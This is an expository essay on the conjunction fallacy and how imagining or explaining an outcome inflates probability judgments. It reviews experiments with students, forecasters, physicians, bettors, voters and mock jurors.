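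Jarvstad and Hahn compared averaging with two other models on their students' ratings of Bill. Averaging correctly predicted whether a student would make the error in 37 of 60 cases, while Bovens and Hartmann's model did so in 30, no better than a coin toss. Wyer's model takes the midpoint between the average of the probabilities and their product. For 10% and 80%, the average is 45% and the product is 8%, so the estimate is 26.5%. Wyer's model came closest to the students' ratings but correctly predicted whether they would make the error in only 34 cases. The differences between these counts were small enough to be due to chance.

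Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, propose that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. In their account, evidence confirms a statement if it makes the statement more probable. A statement can be very probable even if the evidence doesn't confirm it. Most people own an umbrella, for example, and learning that someone has a degree in violin performance hardly changes the chance that they own one. The degree makes it much more likely that they give music lessons, though owning an umbrella is still more likely.

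Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, used such cases to set the two ideas against each other. They told participants that O. has a degree in violin performance and asked which of three statements was most probable:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

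If the probability of the added detail caused the error, most people who made it should have chosen the umbrella. But 83% of them chose the music lessons. In another problem, about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person could ski and only 21% that they had a driving licence, although participants thought a licence more probable. This is strong evidence against averaging as the main cause of the error in problems of this kind.

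The confirmation account makes representativeness more precise. The psychologists Tenenbaum and Griffiths had already proposed measuring how representative evidence is of a hypothesis by dividing the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. This ratio is also a common measure of confirmation.

There is some evidence that people judge confirmation better than probability. In an experiment that Tentori's review describes, 200 students at University College London answered questions about themselves, such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. Other students then estimated how probable each answer was for a man or a woman at the university, and how strongly the person's sex supported it. The first group's answers supplied the correct figures. The judgments of support were more accurate than the estimates of probability, and more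 consistent when the students returned a week or so later. The judgments of support also predicted whether a student's estimate of probability would be too high or too low.

Critics have reported experiments in which confirmation had at most a weak effect on the fallacy, but proponents of the confirmation account dispute that interpretation. The account also doesn't explain some errors, including those about Mr. G. and the blue chips, where the parts of the conjunction were unrelated.

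### Noise, sampling and quantum probability

According to another account, which Tentori's review credits to Costello, people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes. They estimate how common something is by recalling cases, and they misclassify some of them. Suppose someone recalls women like Linda, of whom 5% are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers, and misclassifies 10% of cases. On average, the estimates will be 14% for bank tellers and about 13% for feminist bank tellers. Both are too high because mistakes add more cases to a small group than they remove. The two averages are so close that, in a single judgment, random variation will often make feminist bank tellers seem more common than bank tellers.

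If people are equally likely to misclassify both kinds of case, such reversals should occur in at most about half of judgments. But 85% of students made the error when choosing between the two statements about Linda. The account can produce higher rates if people misclassify combinations more often. Misclassifying 15% of cases, for instance, would raise the average estimate for feminist bank tellers to about 18%.

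Equal random mistakes should also cancel out across a large group. But in the large survey by Toubia and colleagues, the feminist bank teller was still rated more likely on average. Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected the idea that people's beliefs are coherent but disturbed by error, and suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep".

Sampling models also assume that people count cases, but the cases can be imagined. In one version, people know that a few cases are weak evidence, so they move their estimate towards 50%, perhaps by adding to their count one case that fits the description and one that does not. Someone who imagines 20 women like Linda, one of them a bank teller, would estimate 2 in 22, or 9%. Someone who imagines only five women, none of them a feminist bank teller, would estimate 1 in 7, or 14%. A longer description could therefore seem more likely only because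 people imagined fewer cases before answering.

The noise and sampling explanations both imply that the error should become more common as the added detail becomes more probable, because the combination is then closer in probability to the original statement. The violinist problem is therefore evidence against both, unless people recall or imagine music lessons differently from umbrellas.

Quantum models use the mathematics of quantum theory but don't assume that the brain works by quantum physics. They represent a person's view of Linda as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, so a smaller angle means a more probable answer. Considering an answer turns the arrow to point in that answer's direction, so the order of the questions matters.

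Suppose that "bank teller" lies 80 degrees from the arrow, and so has a probability of 3%. "Feminist" lies between them, 30 degrees from the arrow and 50 from "bank teller". Someone who considers feminism first gives it a 75% probability. Thinking of Linda as a feminist makes it easier to think of her as a feminist who works in a bank, so from this new position they give "bank teller" a 41% probability. The probability of both is 0.75 × 0.41, or 31%, about ten times the figure for "bank teller" alone.

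The model predicts that a detail will have this effect if it is likely and brings the original statement closer. But the combined probability can never exceed that of the part the person considers first, which was 75% here. The model therefore cannot explain why some students ranked Peter's two feats together above each one alone. *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori and Crupi, 2013) argues that existing findings either contradict Pothos and Busemeyer's quantum approach or give it only limited support.

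Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, question whether the quantum mathematics is needed. They agree that ordinary Bayesian models cannot explain why the order of questions matters, because in those models answering a question doesn't change the state of mind. But they prove that classical models can fit essentially any data from questions asked in sequence if answering is allowed to change that state. To rule out classical models, researchers would need evidence from decisions that people make jointly instead of one after another.

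### What the accounts imply for someone reading a scenario

Suppose a scenario in which a shipping company goes bankrupt next year includes two other details. The company has an office in a large port, which is almost certain, and its finance director resigns in the spring, which is much less likely but fits the story. If readers average the probabilities of the details, the office inflates their estimates more, and deleting everything obvious would make those estimates more accurate. If they respond to confirmation, the resignation inflates their estimates more and the office has little effect. In that case, they should ask how often finance directors resign at all, as well as how well a resignation would fit a company in trouble.

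Whether a second opinion helps also depends on which account is right. If the mistakes are random, they partly cancel when a reader averages estimates made a few weeks apart or the estimates of several colleagues. But if the colleagues all overrate a story because it fits what they expect, their average will be too high as well. If considering one event changes how people see the next, as in the quantum models, readers should estimate the chance of bankruptcy before they read how it might happen.

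Bovens and Hartmann's argument is a reason to take some details seriously. A fact that the reader can check and the writer could hardly have guessed is evidence that the writer knows the company, while a prediction that anyone could have made is not.

Researchers have not settled how much of the error in the original problems came from the wording, or whether confirmation matters as much as its proponents claim. None of the proposed mechanisms explains the violinist, the runner and the unrelated Mr. G. equally well, so the error may have more than one cause. Tversky and Kahneman expected several causes. They thought that people recall examples when asked how common something is, compare features when asked about a person, and look for a causal link when asked whether two events will happen together.

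## Conjunction errors in experts' forecasts

In July 1982, three months after the students in British Columbia judged the two floods, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most of them were professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes. Their jobs involved forecasting and planning, and many had used scenarios to do this.

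One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Two other questions covered a 30% drop in American oil consumption, one on its own and the other together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Everyone answered on the same nine-option scale as the students, from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more".

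| Who judged | Outcome | Outcome alone | With a cause added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Forecasters | Suspension of diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

These averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating the result. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is about 5% but the geometric mean is 1%. The options 0.1% and 0.5% were next to each other on the answer scale, so adding the invasion raised the typical estimate by about one step.

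The forecasters made the error even though they worked with scenarios for a living. The ratio was larger on the diplomatic question, but the forecasters and the students answered different questions, so this doesn't mean that the forecasters reasoned worse.

### Whether the invasion was only a reminder

The two groups of forecasters probably had different causes of a suspension in mind. Someone who read only about a suspension of relations might have thought of a spy scandal or a quarrel over missiles. The longer question mentioned an invasion, which some forecasters may not have considered otherwise. Those forecasters could then have been right to raise their estimate of a suspension.

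This may explain why the groups differed, but their averages still cannot both be right. Suppose that 0.47% was correct for an invasion and a suspension together, and that the other group thought only of suspensions without an invasion and correctly put those at 0.14%. The probability of a suspension for any reason would then be 0.61%, more than four times that group's answer. The group's mistake would be understandable, but anyone who relied on its forecast would have underestimated the danger.

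If 0.14% was instead the correct probability of a suspension of any kind, the forecasters who read about the invasion gave a figure more than three times too high.

Neither event happened in 1983. An event with a 0.47% chance each year happens about once in 200 years, and one with a 0.14% chance about once in 700, so a single year without a suspension doesn't show which group's estimate was closer.

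Splitting the higher figure into its parts helps show whether it was reasonable. If an invasion had a 10% chance of leading to a suspension, a 0.47% chance of both implies a 4.7% chance of an invasion. That was not absurd in 1982, when Poland was under martial law. But the United States had maintained diplomatic relations after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, so 10% may be too high. If the chance of a suspension after an invasion was 5%, the implied chance of an invasion would be 9.4%.

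Some results suggest that an added detail raises estimates partly by reminding people of a possibility they had not considered. Adding a cause had less effect on the oil question than on the diplomatic one, Tversky and Kahneman suspect because a large drop in oil consumption already makes people think of higher prices. Adding a motive for a crime had the most effect when readers would not have thought of it themselves. The Linda problem gives a rough idea of the size of the reminder effect, though a character sketch may not be a good guide to diplomatic forecasts. When separate groups rated each version, the "whether or not" wording, which merely mentions feminism, raised the bank teller's rating half as much as saying that she was a feminist.

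A reminder cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the heart-attack problem, each student read both statements, so all of them had been reminded that older men have more heart attacks. If only the reminder mattered, they should have applied it to both statements, but more than half still chose the narrower one.

Tversky and Kahneman describe only two versions of each question. A third group in Istanbul, asked for the probability of a suspension "whether or not the Soviet Union invades Poland", would have helped to separate the explanations. If the invasion served only as a reminder, this group should have answered at least 0.47%. An answer near 0.14% would have suggested that stating the invasion as part of the forecast inflated the estimate in some other way.

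This makes it hard for forecasters to correct their own estimates. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* commented that someone who has just judged a detailed scenario may suspect they would have given a less detailed one a lower estimate, but cannot tell how much lower. Lowering every estimate for a detailed forecast would be a mistake if people are instead underestimating the likelihood of outcomes whose causes nobody has mentioned.

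### Physicians and unlikely symptoms

The people in Istanbul were experts in forecasting, but not necessarily in oil or Soviet diplomacy. Tversky and Kahneman also tested experts in their own field by giving medical problems to 103 specialists in internal medicine, of whom 37 were taking a postgraduate course at Harvard and 66 treated patients at the New England Medical Center.

In one problem, a woman had a blood clot in her lungs, with partial paralysis as the unusual symptom and shortness of breath as the typical one. In each of the five problems, most physicians ranked the combination of the two symptoms above the unusual symptom alone. The share ranged from 73% to 100% and averaged 91%.

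Misreading does not explain the physicians' errors, since almost all of them said afterwards that they had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis alone. Another 32 physicians, at Stanford, ranked the same lists by how representative each item was of the patient's condition. In all five problems, their average rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with the rankings by probability.

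Each physician also ranked some lists that included either the unusual symptom or the combination, but not both. On those lists the combination had an average rank of 2.8 and the unusual symptom 4.3, where 1 is the most likely. When both appeared on the same list, the average ranks were 2.7 and 4.6. Seeing the combination therefore did not lead the physicians to rank the unusual symptom as more likely, which it should have done if the combination had reminded them of something relevant.

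Shortness of breath doesn't cause partial paralysis, so this error resembles the one in the Linda problem more than the one about the invasion of Poland. The added symptom makes the description fit a typical patient. Medical training may have contributed to the error, because physicians, unlike many other people, know that shortness of breath is typical of a lung clot.

### Bets on football matches

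Football bets allow a cleaner test because they can combine unrelated matches. A Barcelona win over Getafe is no reason to expect Everton to beat Arsenal. A bettor who thinks both results together are more likely than the Everton win alone therefore cannot claim that the Barcelona match reminded them of a reason Everton might win.

*Making the seemingly impossible appear possible* (Nilsson and Andersson, 2010) reports that people often broke the conjunction rule when judging bets on combinations of football results. An unlikely or moderately likely result, such as Stoke City beating Manchester United, seemed more likely to them when combined with one or two expected results, such as Liverpool beating Wigan. Adding another unlikely result did not have this effect. However, the sample was small, and the participants bet only 1.8 times a month on average.

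*Overconfidence bias and conjunction fallacy in predicting outcomes of football matches* (Erceg and Galic, 2013) compared 67 men who bet frequently with 63 who bet a few times a year at most. Fourteen of the frequent bettors bet every day and another 31 bet a few times a week. In the frequent group, 93% rated their knowledge of European football as good or excellent, compared with 32% in the other group.

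The men judged 74 single results of matches due that week in eight European leagues, then 40 pairs of those results. A betting service's odds implied that ten of the single results had a better than 60% chance. The researchers paired these either with each other or with results that had less than a 35% chance. The instructions stressed that a pair would win only if both results came true. Half the men said whether each bet would win and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, while the other half estimated how many times out of 100 it would win.

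| | Frequent bettors | Occasional bettors and non-bettors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, asked for confidence | 57% | 53% |
| Correct predictions, asked for wins out of 100 | 65% | 63% |
| Pairs that broke the rule, asked for confidence | 49% | 43% |
| Pairs that broke the rule, asked for wins out of 100 | 53% | 36% |

The frequent bettors predicted the results slightly better but broke the conjunction rule more often. Their knowledge of football evidently did not help them combine the probabilities of two results. They may not have been very expert, though. The researchers chose a home win, a draw or an away win at random for each bet, in the proportions in which these usually occur. Someone who answered "no" to every bet on a single match could therefore expect to be right about 63% of the time, more often than the frequent bettors who stated their confidence.

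The bettors could not go back to their earlier answers, so some of the violations may have come from inconsistency over a long questionnaire. But the gap between the probability of a pair and that of a single result was fairly large. If one result has a 30% chance and an unrelated one has a 65% chance, the chance of both is 19.5%, about a third lower than 30%. Small random changes in a bettor's estimates would not often make the pair seem more likely than the single result.

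Erceg and Galic think that weighted averaging probably explains the errors best. On this account, people average the chances of the two results instead of multiplying them, and give more weight to the less likely one. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, results with chances of 30% and 65% would combine to 40.5%, so the pair would seem more likely than the less likely result alone. Combining the 30% result with a 25% one would give 26.5%, which is below 30%. This matches what Nilsson and Andersson found when they combined two unlikely results. Averaging explained the violinist problem poorly, where the details fitted a person to different degrees, but it may matter more when people combine unrelated events whose chances they have just estimated.

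The comparison between the two groups has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited friends and acquaintances. The frequent bettors were older and less educated on average, although adjusting for age and education did not change the conclusions. The study also cannot show whether frequent betting makes people worse at judging combinations or whether people who overrate combinations are more attracted to betting.

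### Referendums and the World Cup

People do not always make as many conjunction errors in real forecasts as in problems about invented characters. *Linda versus World-Cup* (Teigen et al., 1996) compared a three-statement version of the Linda problem with estimates of Norway's chances in three coming World Cup matches. People made conjunction errors about the matches too, but much less often than about Linda. The size of the effect depended partly on whether the events were equally likely and on whether people were predicting good or bad outcomes.

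However, people can still make conjunction errors about familiar events that are actually going to happen. In a further study, *Conjunction errors in the prediction of referendum outcomes*, Teigen et al. (1996) asked Norwegian voters about the 1994 referendums in Finland, Sweden and Norway on joining the European Union. The voters judged the chances of a yes or a no in each country, and of various combinations. A large majority made conjunction errors, even though they knew the subject well.

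Many of them rated a yes in both Sweden and Norway as at least as likely as a yes in Norway. The researchers counted equal ratings as errors, which may overstate the problem. A voter who was sure that Norway would say yes only if Sweden did could reasonably rate the two outcomes equally. Rating the combination higher would still be wrong, however strongly one country's vote might influence the other's.

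Teigen et al. suggest that using realistic, familiar events does not reduce conjunction errors when people see the events as causally determined. That could explain why the results differed from those for the World Cup matches, since people can easily imagine one referendum influencing the next. The results from the forecasters in Istanbul, who also judged events with a plausible causal link, fit the same pattern.

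Voters also made fewer conjunction errors when they judged outcomes they did not want. Supporters of membership made the fewest errors about combinations of no votes, and opponents made fewer errors about combinations of yes votes.

### Explanations in a forecasting tournament

Forecasting tournaments could provide much better evidence, because they score many people's estimates against what happens. Organizers could also check whether those estimates are consistent. For example, a forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 30% chance by June and a 25% chance by December has made an error, since any ceasefire reached by June has also been reached by December. The same check would work for forecasts of an outcome with and without a stated cause.

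In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether forecasters' written reasoning was connected with their accuracy. They had a language model score 55,463 explanations from a 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament for 60 patterns of reasoning. One pattern, "scenario reasoning", meant considering several ways in which events might turn out. It had almost no connection with accuracy once the researchers took the other patterns into account. We can learn little from this about the danger of a single detailed story, since forecasters scored higher on this pattern for considering more than one.

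Human readers gave longer explanations higher ratings, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count. But length had practically no correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts, so readers seem to have given forecasters credit for length that did not make a given forecast more reliable.

However, forecasters who tended to write at length were somewhat more accurate over a whole season, with a correlation of 0.24. In a newer set of forecasts, readers again preferred longer explanations, but their ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than the model's scores did. Facts and counterarguments can also make an explanation longer without adding events to a scenario. Karvetski and colleagues scored each explanation separately, so their results do not show how often the forecasters broke the conjunction rule.

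### How far this applies to technology experts

There is very little direct evidence about experts who forecast technology. The closest is the Istanbul study, in which some participants worked in industry and one question was about the oil market. But neither of its pairs of questions was about a new technology, and the questions in the later studies were about football and referendums.

Yudkowsky nevertheless ends *Conjunction Fallacy* by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. It is reasonable to suspect futurists of the same error. The physicians had years of training and the frequent bettors saw new results every week, but neither group reliably avoided it. People who forecast new technologies over decades have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Erceg and Galic cite Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman's argument that even experts judge badly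 in fields that are hard to predict and offer little chance to learn their regularities.

Still, the size of the error in one field can't be assumed to hold in another. Adding a cause multiplied the Istanbul forecasters' estimate by 3.4 in one question and 1.6 in the other, although the same kind of people answered both. An engineer may know the possible causes of a development so well that naming one has little effect.

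Researchers could easily test this directly with three groups of battery engineers. The first would estimate the probability that the price of electric cars will halve within ten years. The second would estimate the probability of both that price fall and a breakthrough in solid-state batteries, and the third would estimate the probability of the price fall "whether or not" the breakthrough happens. The third group's answers would help to show whether mentioning the breakthrough had reminded the engineers of a real possibility or had merely made the forecast more convincing.

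## How imagining or explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without the changes in wording used in the experiments described so far, which usually added a cause or other detail to a forecast. Before the 1976 US presidential election, some students imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave Carter a better chance than the others did, although they had learned nothing new about the race from the exercise.

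Imagining an outcome can mean picturing it or thinking of reasons for it. Someone can picture a candidate celebrating on election night without any idea how she won, or list reasons why she might win without picturing anything. People may also treat how easy either task is as a clue to how likely the outcome is. A scenario usually gives readers both pictures and reasons, which saves them the effort of finding their own.

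### Picturing an outcome

Carroll (1978) reported the election experiment, with 97 undergraduates, in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, apparently because people create causal links when they explain. Carroll suspected that an event could seem more likely simply because it had become easier to imagine. He therefore had some students explain the victory as well as imagine it, but their forecasts did not differ from those of students who only imagined it.

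This is weaker evidence against the role of explanation than it may seem. If Carroll divided the students evenly between the two candidates and two sets of instructions, each combination had only about 24 students, and a moderate difference can easily go undetected in groups that small. Students told only to imagine the victory may also have thought of reasons for it, since it is hard to spend long imagining an election win without wondering how it happened.

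In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches at the end of the season, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. This is odd, because teams earn invitations by winning matches, so students who had come to think more highly of the team should also have expected more wins. Perhaps imagining a good season made students think of the bowl game, while predicting a record made them think about the other matches.

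Imagining an event can also change what people expect to happen to themselves, and even what they do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and they came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 study) cites both results as evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely.

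The cable result is striking because it concerns a real decision rather than a rating, but it is hard to tell whether the homeowners' estimates of probability influenced that decision. Imagining an evening's viewing may simply have made them want the service more. They could also make the imagined event happen by subscribing, whereas a student who imagined a Carter victory had almost no influence on the election.

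### Explaining an outcome

The best-known early experiment on explanation used psychiatric case histories. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes how Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) asked people to read a patient's detailed history and explain why the patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Although the participants knew that the event was hypothetical, they afterwards thought the patient was more likely to do what they had explained.

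A detailed life history contains something to support almost any ending. Suppose a history contains five facts that make suicide more likely and five that make it less likely. Someone who has just explained a suicide might remember all of the first five but only two of the others. If they judge by what comes to mind, five of the seven facts point to suicide, compared with only half of those in the history. Each of the five may be good evidence, but the person's mistake is forgetting that the task required them to look only for facts that support suicide.

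Later experiments found the same effect with elections, sporting events and theories about society. Anderson found that people who had explained a social theory were still more confident a week later that it was true. People also thought their own success more likely after explaining why they might do well on an upcoming anagram task. Hirt and Markman cite evidence that such explanations can affect later behaviour too, so an inflated forecast may partly come true because someone made it, as with the cable subscriptions.

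### How easy the outcome is to imagine

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine contracting a disease. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, people who imagined having them thought the disease more likely than people who only read about them. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, trying to imagine them made the disease seem less likely. Attention alone cannot explain this difference, because a difficult attempt also draws attention to the disease, perhaps even more than an easy one, since it takes longer. People seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they would not catch the disease.

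The difficulty of imagining an outcome is often a poor guide to its likelihood. A sore throat is easier to picture than a slow loss of kidney function, but that doesn't make a person at high risk of kidney disease any safer. Someone who knows little about banking may be unable to imagine how a large bank could fail within a week, and may mistake their own ignorance for evidence that it could not. Asking people to imagine an unfamiliar danger can therefore make them take it less seriously, unless they get help with the details.

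When a real possibility is easy to imagine, people may also take it seriously when they might otherwise dismiss it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports that mock jurors who read about a murder in which DNA evidence matched the defendant gave more weight to the defendant's claim of coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. For instance, a one-in-a-million chance of a match means that about five people in a city of five million would match, and those five people are easier to picture than the odds.

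*The availability heuristic revisited* describes an experiment that tested whether people use the feeling of ease as evidence by giving 28 undergraduates a reason to distrust it. Some believed that an irrelevant feature of the setting was making it easier to recall examples, and others believed it was making recall harder. Those who thought they were being helped gave the lowest estimates of frequency, and those who thought they were being hindered gave the highest. This makes sense if students took examples recalled despite a hindrance as a sign that there were many, but did not draw that conclusion from examples recalled with help. The experiment was small and concerned everyday frequencies, not future events, but it suggests that people can discount ease when they notice another cause for it, such as having recently seen the outcome in a film.

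### Treating the outcome as true

Psychologists have usually attributed the effects of imagining or explaining an outcome to availability. On this account, after people give reasons for an outcome, those reasons come to mind more easily when they judge how likely it is. The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a different mechanism in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of studies that asked people to imagine or explain outcomes. To explain why a patient joined the Peace Corps, a person has to assume for the moment that the patient did join. Koehler argues that this temporary assumption is enough to raise confidence in the outcome.

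In this account, the outcome first becomes what Koehler calls the focal hypothesis, the one possibility the person is attending to. The person assumes it is true and asks how well it fits the evidence. This changes how the person sees the problem, interprets the evidence and looks for more. Suppose the history mentions that the patient has changed jobs four times. Someone explaining the patient's suicide may see this as a sign of despair and look for other signs, while someone explaining why the patient joined the Peace Corps may see it as a search for purpose.

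An outcome can fit a patient's history well and still be very unlikely. Suppose that 2% of patients will eventually volunteer abroad, and that a history like this one fits 80% of those who will and 40% of those who won't. Among 1,000 patients, it would fit 16 of the 20 future volunteers and 392 of the other 980. Only 16 of these 408 patients, or about 4%, would volunteer. Someone who assumes that the patient volunteers can see that the history fits well, but has no reason to think about the 392 non-volunteers it also fits.

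Koehler's account predicts that any task that makes people treat an outcome as true will raise their confidence in it, even if they don't have to explain or picture anything. For example, a manager who draws up a budget for a merged company has to assume that the merger will go ahead, and so should come to think it more likely. Having to explain the merger as well should make little difference, which is consistent with what Carroll found about elections. The manager should also begin to underrate the alternatives and to see mixed news from the negotiations as a good sign. Explaining an alternative outcome could serve as a remedy, because it would make the manager treat that alternative as true.

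The experiment on diseases is harder to reconcile with this account. People who tried to imagine the harder symptoms also had to suppose that they had the disease, yet they came to think it less likely. Perhaps they never managed to suppose this, or the disease did not seem to fit what they knew about themselves. In either case, the ease of imagining an outcome still matters, and assuming that it is true does not always make it seem likelier.

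Evidence from other kinds of task is mixed. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, found that explaining changed which hypotheses people thought of but not how they evaluated them. If that is also true of forecasts, explaining an outcome does harm mainly by keeping people from thinking of other outcomes, and less by distorting how they judge the evidence. But *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* reports that people who commit to a simple but unlikely explanation can go on to overestimate how common its cause is. This is closer to what we would expect from Koehler's account, although committing to an explanation is a stronger step than briefly assuming it.

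Mental images may also have an influence of their own. In *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, Rivadulla-Duró argues that imagining something, like seeing it, inclines people to believe it, though only implicitly. This would explain why imagined events affect attitudes and behaviour in much the same way as perceived ones. Philosophers commonly hold that imagining does not incline people to believe, because someone who imagines winning a piano contest is not inclined to believe that it really happened. Rivadulla-Duró's view could account for some of the effect of picturing an outcome, but it does not explain why written reasons also have an effect, unless people form pictures while they write.

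### Imagining the same event repeatedly

People who worry or write about an event usually imagine it many times. Anderson (1983) found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more likely they thought they were to do it. But Anderson asked them to imagine a different occasion each time, so the experiment did not show what happens when someone imagines exactly the same event repeatedly.

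In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested this with 30 students at Boston University. The students listed people, places and portable objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. A week later, each student imagined 90 events that might happen within five years, spending 12.5 seconds on each. A third of the events had to be pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. For instance, a student might imagine a pleasant encounter with a certain friend at the Fenway Park baseball ground that involved a cell phone. All the students said afterwards that they had never thought of these events before.

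The next day the students imagined half of the events three more times each. After a ten-minute break they imagined all 90 once more and rated them on scales from 1 to 5. They had therefore imagined each event either once or four times that day.

| Kind of event | Plausibility, imagined once | Plausibility, imagined four times | Ease, imagined once | Ease, imagined four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
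| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 4.02 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.04 | 3.98 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

Repetition made the pleasant and unpleasant events seem clearly more plausible, but the increase for neutral events was small enough to be due to chance. The neutral events still became much easier to imagine, with an increase about three quarters as large as for the others. This suggests that making an event easier to imagine is not enough to make it seem more plausible.

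Szpunar and Schacter think that emotion may help people retain the details that build up each time they imagine an event. The students rated repeated events as more detailed, even though they had been told not to add anything. Those whose emotional events gained the most plausibility also tended to report larger gains in arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease (0.42) and detail (0.38). But these correlations come from only 30 people and do not show which change caused which.

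Another possible explanation is that repetition raised every event towards the same level of plausibility, and neutral events may have started close to it. After imagining the events once, students found emotional ones less plausible than neutral ones, but after four times all three kinds had reached about 2.8. The initial difference was reasonable, because when 15 of the students estimated their daily experiences over the next five years, they expected 44% to be neutral and only 18% unpleasant. Szpunar and Schacter suggest that repeatedly imagining bad events could worsen the bleak expectations of people with depression or anxiety.

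The researchers asked the students to rate plausibility rather than probability because they feared that such specific events would all seem too improbable to compare. Meeting a certain friend at a certain ballpark, in an event involving a certain object, is very improbable even if nothing about it is strange. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repetition can raise plausibility, but it did not measure whether the students' probability estimates rose too, as they would if the students had a plausibility bias.

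### Where the effect weakens or reverses

Imagining an outcome has less effect on the predictions of people with strong loyalties. In one experiment, people wrote about a team winning an upcoming college football game before predicting the result. Writing about the win influenced the predictions of people who supported neither team, but fans still tended to expect the result they wanted. A story about an election might similarly sway an undecided reader's forecast but barely change a party activist's.

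Good information about probabilities also helps. In the experiments on simple explanations, people stopped preferring the simpler explanation when the figures clearly supported a more complicated one. Forecasts of unfamiliar events rarely come with figures that clear, so an easily imagined story can have more influence on the estimate.

But figures can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found in a series of experiments that people lowered their estimates of an outcome when they learned the probabilities of the separate pathways leading to it. Suppose a factory has a 4% chance of closing because of a strike and a 3% chance of closing because of a fire. Because each figure is small, a reader may conclude the factory is safe, even though these and other causes together could make closure quite likely. Describing a cause can therefore make an outcome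 seem more or less likely, depending partly on whether the description includes numbers.

### Writers and readers

Writing a scenario involves nearly everything that raised confidence in these experiments. The writer has to treat the outcome as true, find reasons for it and picture it, often many times over several months, until the whole sequence comes to mind easily. Szpunar and Schacter's results suggest that this repetition will make a frightening or exciting outcome seem even more plausible. The writer may therefore finish more confident because the story has become familiar, even without having learned anything about the world.

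Unlike the participants, writers usually choose the outcome they write about. Someone who writes about a banking crisis may have thought one likely before starting, so high confidence at the end need not come from the writing. An estimate made before the first draft would show how much the writer's confidence has changed. To find out how much of that change the evidence justifies, the writer could give a colleague the new facts without the story and ask for an estimate before and after reading them.

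Imagining an event can make it seem likelier even when someone else invented it, as when people read a scenario. In experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people came to expect events more strongly after imagining them, although the researchers had chosen the events. Tešić and Hahn note that research has consistently found that providing an explanation for an event increases people's confidence in it. Readers can also become absorbed in a story, which may persuade them in other ways.

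A reader could even end up more confident in a scenario than its writer. *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, by Koehler and Harvey, describes experiments in which some people answered questions and others only judged the answers. The people who answered were less confident in their answers than the observers were when the task was to identify countries, but the difference was much smaller when the task was to date historical events. These were questions of fact, and forecasts might not give the same result. But people who work out an answer may remember the others they considered, and the same could be true of people who write scenarios. A writer who tried four versions of an event knows how easily it could have gone differently, but the reader sees only the one the writer kept.

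## Stories, coherence and the narrative fallacy

People who read a scenario get its events in order with the causes filled in, but jurors have to work out both themselves. Witnesses describe parts of what happened in a jumbled order, some crucial events had no witness, and the rules of evidence often keep out testimony about motives. Psychologists have therefore used mock trials to study how people turn scattered facts into a story, and how the story affects what they believe and how sure they are.

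### How jurors turn evidence into a story

*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) proposes a "story model" of how jurors reach a verdict. In this model, jurors build a causal account of what happened instead of weighing the evidence piece by piece. They learn which verdicts the law allows and choose the one that best matches their account.

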